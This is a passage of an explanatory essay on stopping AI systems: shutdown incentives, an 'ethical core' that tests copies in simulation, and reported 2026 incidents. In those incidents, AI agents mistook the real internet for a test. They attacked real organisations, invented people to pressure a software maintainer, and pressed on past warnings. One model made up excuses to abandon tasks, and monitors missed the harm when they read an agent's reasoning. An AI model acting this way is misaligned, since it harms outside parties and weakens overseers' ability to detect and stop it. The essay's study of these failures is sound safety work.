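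A more serious objection is that the robot loses its reason to defer as it becomes confident. If it puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring to a faultless person is worth 9.9, so it does better not to ask a person who errs more than about 2 percent of the time. Acting without asking is sensible if the confidence is justified. But Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that if programmers make a mistake in describing what people might value, the robot can be confident, wrong and without an incentive to obey a shutdown command, just when people most need to be able to switch it off.

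The game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. In 2024 Andrew Garber and colleagues analysed a version without this assumption and found that a robot may sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. In the example, someone who can't see the relevant facts has to guess and will be wrong half the time, so deferring to them is worth 0.5, less than acting.

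### When to press the button

Both proposals concern whether a stop will work. Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late* (2018), object that neither specifies when someone should press the button, which for other machines would be called the trigger. If people wait until the system misbehaves, some of the harm has already happened. To act earlier, they need a way to detect what is coming, and most of the safety then depends on that detection.

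One of their examples is a driverless car that keeps learning on the road. The car slows down when it recognises people standing at junctions, so it might gradually "unlearn" how to recognise them in order to arrive sooner. Nothing would seem wrong until it sped through a junction where someone was waiting.

Arnold and Scheutz would ideally build systems from explicit rules, so that engineers could verify the systems' behavior in advance. They expect most designers not to do this, and propose an "ethical core" for systems whose workings nobody can inspect. The core runs underneath the AI software, on the same hardware, where the software cannot detect or alter it.

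At irregular intervals, the core matches a simulated world to what the system's sensors detect. It then copies the whole system and runs the copy in the simulation while the original keeps working. In the simulation, the copy faces an ethically difficult situation for which the core has a correct response. The core deletes the copy if it passes. If it fails, the core freezes the original too, and a minimal shutdown program takes over the motors and brings the machine to a state where someone can turn it off.

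Testing a copy lets the original continue its real task. Only the copy experiences the simulation, so the original can't learn from it what tests look like. The original also can't connect a shutdown with anything it did, because the failure happened in the simulation. This addresses the learning problem without changing the learning method.

The proposal describes a rescue robot that earns reward by reporting the locations of wounded people. The robot learns that it can earn more by wounding healthy people and reporting them. A person with a red button would find out only after the robot had wounded someone, while the core might detect the problem when the copy attacks a simulated bystander.

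### Who writes the scenarios

Arnold and Scheutz argue that it is much easier to generate a difficult situation together with its solution than to solve it from inside. This is plausible for a learning firewall, another of their examples, because people agree that it should reject attacks, but less so for ethically ambiguous conditions, where people dispute the solution. Arnold and Scheutz also leave open how to judge a system that merely allows harm nearby, or whose choices do damage only over many years.

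Rare failures are also hard to find. If a system behaves badly in one situation out of 1,000 and the core picks situations at random, the core needs about 3,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of finding a bad one. At one test an hour, that takes four months. The system keeps learning during that time, so the early results go out of date. The core can also shut down a healthy system by mistake. If it wrongly fails one good response in 1,000, this happens about every six weeks at the same testing rate.

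It is also optimistic to assume that test scenarios are chosen at random, because people have to think of the scenarios, or of the parts that a program combines into them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tests each model in many simulated situations before release. After several of its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises, Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its tests had never included an exercise that showed mixed signs of being simulated and real and that could not be solved within the exercise's limits. It has since added one.

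### Tests that look like tests

The core also fails if the copy can tell it is in a simulation, because it could then behave well only there. Arnold and Scheutz compared this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut emissions only during them. They wanted a simulation that the system's sensors could not distinguish from the real world, and thought video-game engines were already close to this for robots.

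The evidence from 2026 on AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by operating software, is discouraging. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in April that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite measures to hide them. Later that year, its researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the experiments reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) because the model recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. The researchers think that one newer Claude model behaved better than its predecessors partly because it mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

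In Anthropic's incidents, models made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as a test. Arnold and Scheutz did not discuss this mistake. Four Claude models were each given a security exercise and told they had no internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they attacked real organisations. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as an elaborate simulation.

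Anthropic tested whether the signs that the systems were real had been too faint to notice. It showed each response Mythos 5 had received from the systems it contacted to a separate copy of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 percent of the responses to come from real systems. During the incident, only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions were followed by a clear recognition of such a sign. The model could recognise the evidence, but the context of the task pushed it towards the interpretation that let it continue.

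Anthropic suggests that training may contribute to models' habit of assuming they are in a simulation. Models learn largely in simulated environments, so that assumption has usually been correct. An ethical core would not reinforce the habit, because it tests copies of the system and deletes them, so the original never experiences the tests. But a system that already had the habit could still pass every test it believed was real, then cause harm in a real situation it mistook for a test.

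One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part, because its name closely matched the fictional target's. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69 to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. A trigger that fired when the model concluded that its target was real would have fired here, but it would not have checked whether the model had permission.

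### Stopping before the first harmful step

UK AISI had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted harmful code to a stranger's software project and invented other people to press him to accept it. He refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

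To find out what would have stopped the model, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the run from just before the attack, with simulated responses in place of the internet. An agent on a long task works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm someone, but it still went ahead in every replay even with all 16.

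An outright instruction worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12 percent), although with so few replays the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 31 percent. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports a similar figure from Anthropic's replays. The attack started in 13 percent of them when an explicit warning of harm was added beforehand, down from 83 percent without it. So the model mostly obeyed a clear warning, but did not conclude from the facts alone that it should not attack.

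Timing mattered even more. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this momentum, and found it in the earlier incidents too. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40 percent when it had taken three more steps since.

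The fighter jet's collision-avoidance system activates at the last moment when recovery is still possible. For Mythos 5, that moment seems to have come before its first harmful step, so a trigger has to act while the agent is still planning and repeat the reminder before each risky action.

The behaviour varies between models. In replays from the same point in the test, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 percent of the time and three other models did so 0 to 13 percent of the time, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they analysed, from two companies, often continued an attack that the models themselves described as harmful when asked.

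All of these replays were simulations, so a model that concluded it was in one was right, and it is hard to say how often the same model would attack real people. UK AISI's researchers nonetheless advise testers to count harmful behaviour as evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The incidents support this advice, because a model that behaves harmfully whenever it concludes that nothing is real is safe only if it never reaches that conclusion by mistake. One of Anthropic's research models reached that conclusion in 75 percent of replays that began from a point where the internet was real.

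### Triggers outside the agent

A trigger that relies on the agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

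Hiding the reasoning from the monitor does not work in every case. In the incident with the research model, the same monitor raised the alarm only because the model had written that it was causing harm; its actions alone looked like a normal exercise. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and responding to either alarm, would have caught both cases but, as with any one-of-two rule, would also add false trips.

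The 79 percent result suggests another check, in which a separate copy of the model judges each new piece of evidence without the history of the task. If its judgements were independent, at least one of the first three would identify a real system 99 percent of the time, but they probably aren't, since the same model makes them all. The 79 percent also comes only from encounters with real systems, so it doesn't show how often a copy would mistake a simulated system for a real one and stop a legitimate test.

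Asking the agent itself is less dependable. Anthropic paused the record of the incident at different points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Up to 88 percent of the answers acknowledged that it might be when the model had just settled on its plan, but the figure later fell close to zero. The model was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27 percent against 13) if the question promised that no operator would read the answer.

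Anthropic already had triggers that would have ended the three incidents it studied in depth. The instructions given to the models would have set off its cyberattack filters almost at once. But every exercise of this kind includes instructions to attack, which would also set off the filters, so testers run these exercises with the filters off, for much the same reason that pilots switched off their ground warnings. A more selective filter, which judges each action before it happens and was instructed to let normal exercise activity through, would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's.

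### Agents that stop and ask

An agent that recognises a problem also needs a way to stop. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the exercise. It issued the abort command, but a configuration error meant the command did nothing. It tried seven more times and, between attempts, broke into someone else's system. This was a missed trip, like the dead kill switch at Goodwood, except that here the machine was trying to stop itself. An engineer could have found the fault by giving an agent an impossible task and checking that the abort command ended the session.

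The research model had no such command. Its target had shut down automatically partway through the exercise, and the model searched for another. In replays, Anthropic told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. It then gave up every time, within four steps of losing its target. When replays started later, after the model had begun reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten steps only 40 percent of the time.

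Whether an agent uses such an option depends on its training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and it earned reward on them only by accepting failure. The other had no such tasks and lost reward for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version because staff found it more usable and early evidence suggested that the impossible tasks might make a model lazy. The company now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, further training with a wider set of such tasks lowered the model's average score for self-serving reasoning to about 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

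Anthropic tested whether models would stop, as they should, when the only way to complete a simulated task was not permitted. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Sonnet 5 in 12 percent. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program running the exercise was designed to provoke misbehaviour.

The company gives much less information about needless pauses. Late in Mythos 5's training, an automated check flagged about 2 percent of episodes because the model had argued its way around a rule. In 18.6 percent of those, the model had made up an excuse to give up, which works out to roughly four in every 1,000 episodes overall. These figures leave out needless questions asked in good faith, which are presumably what annoyed the staff.

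*Robots That Ask For Help* (Allen Ren and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to control one of the two errors. A language model lists a robot's possible next steps and scores each one. The researchers first run it on example tasks with known answers and find the score that the correct step reaches in, say, 85 percent of cases. In use, the robot acts if exactly one step reaches that score, and otherwise asks a person. The correct step then reaches that score at least 85 percent of the time, which limits how often the robot confidently does the wrong thing. The method does not limit needless questions, and raising the 85 percent to 95 produces more of them. The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the examples, and an exercise accidentally connected to the internet would not.

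Training has to balance the same two errors. If an agent loses 1 point for a needless question and 100 for a harmful action, it scores highest by asking whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 percent. But in a simulated environment, a harmful action lowers the score only if someone has written a penalty for it. If questions are penalized and harmful actions are not, the agent scores highest by never asking.
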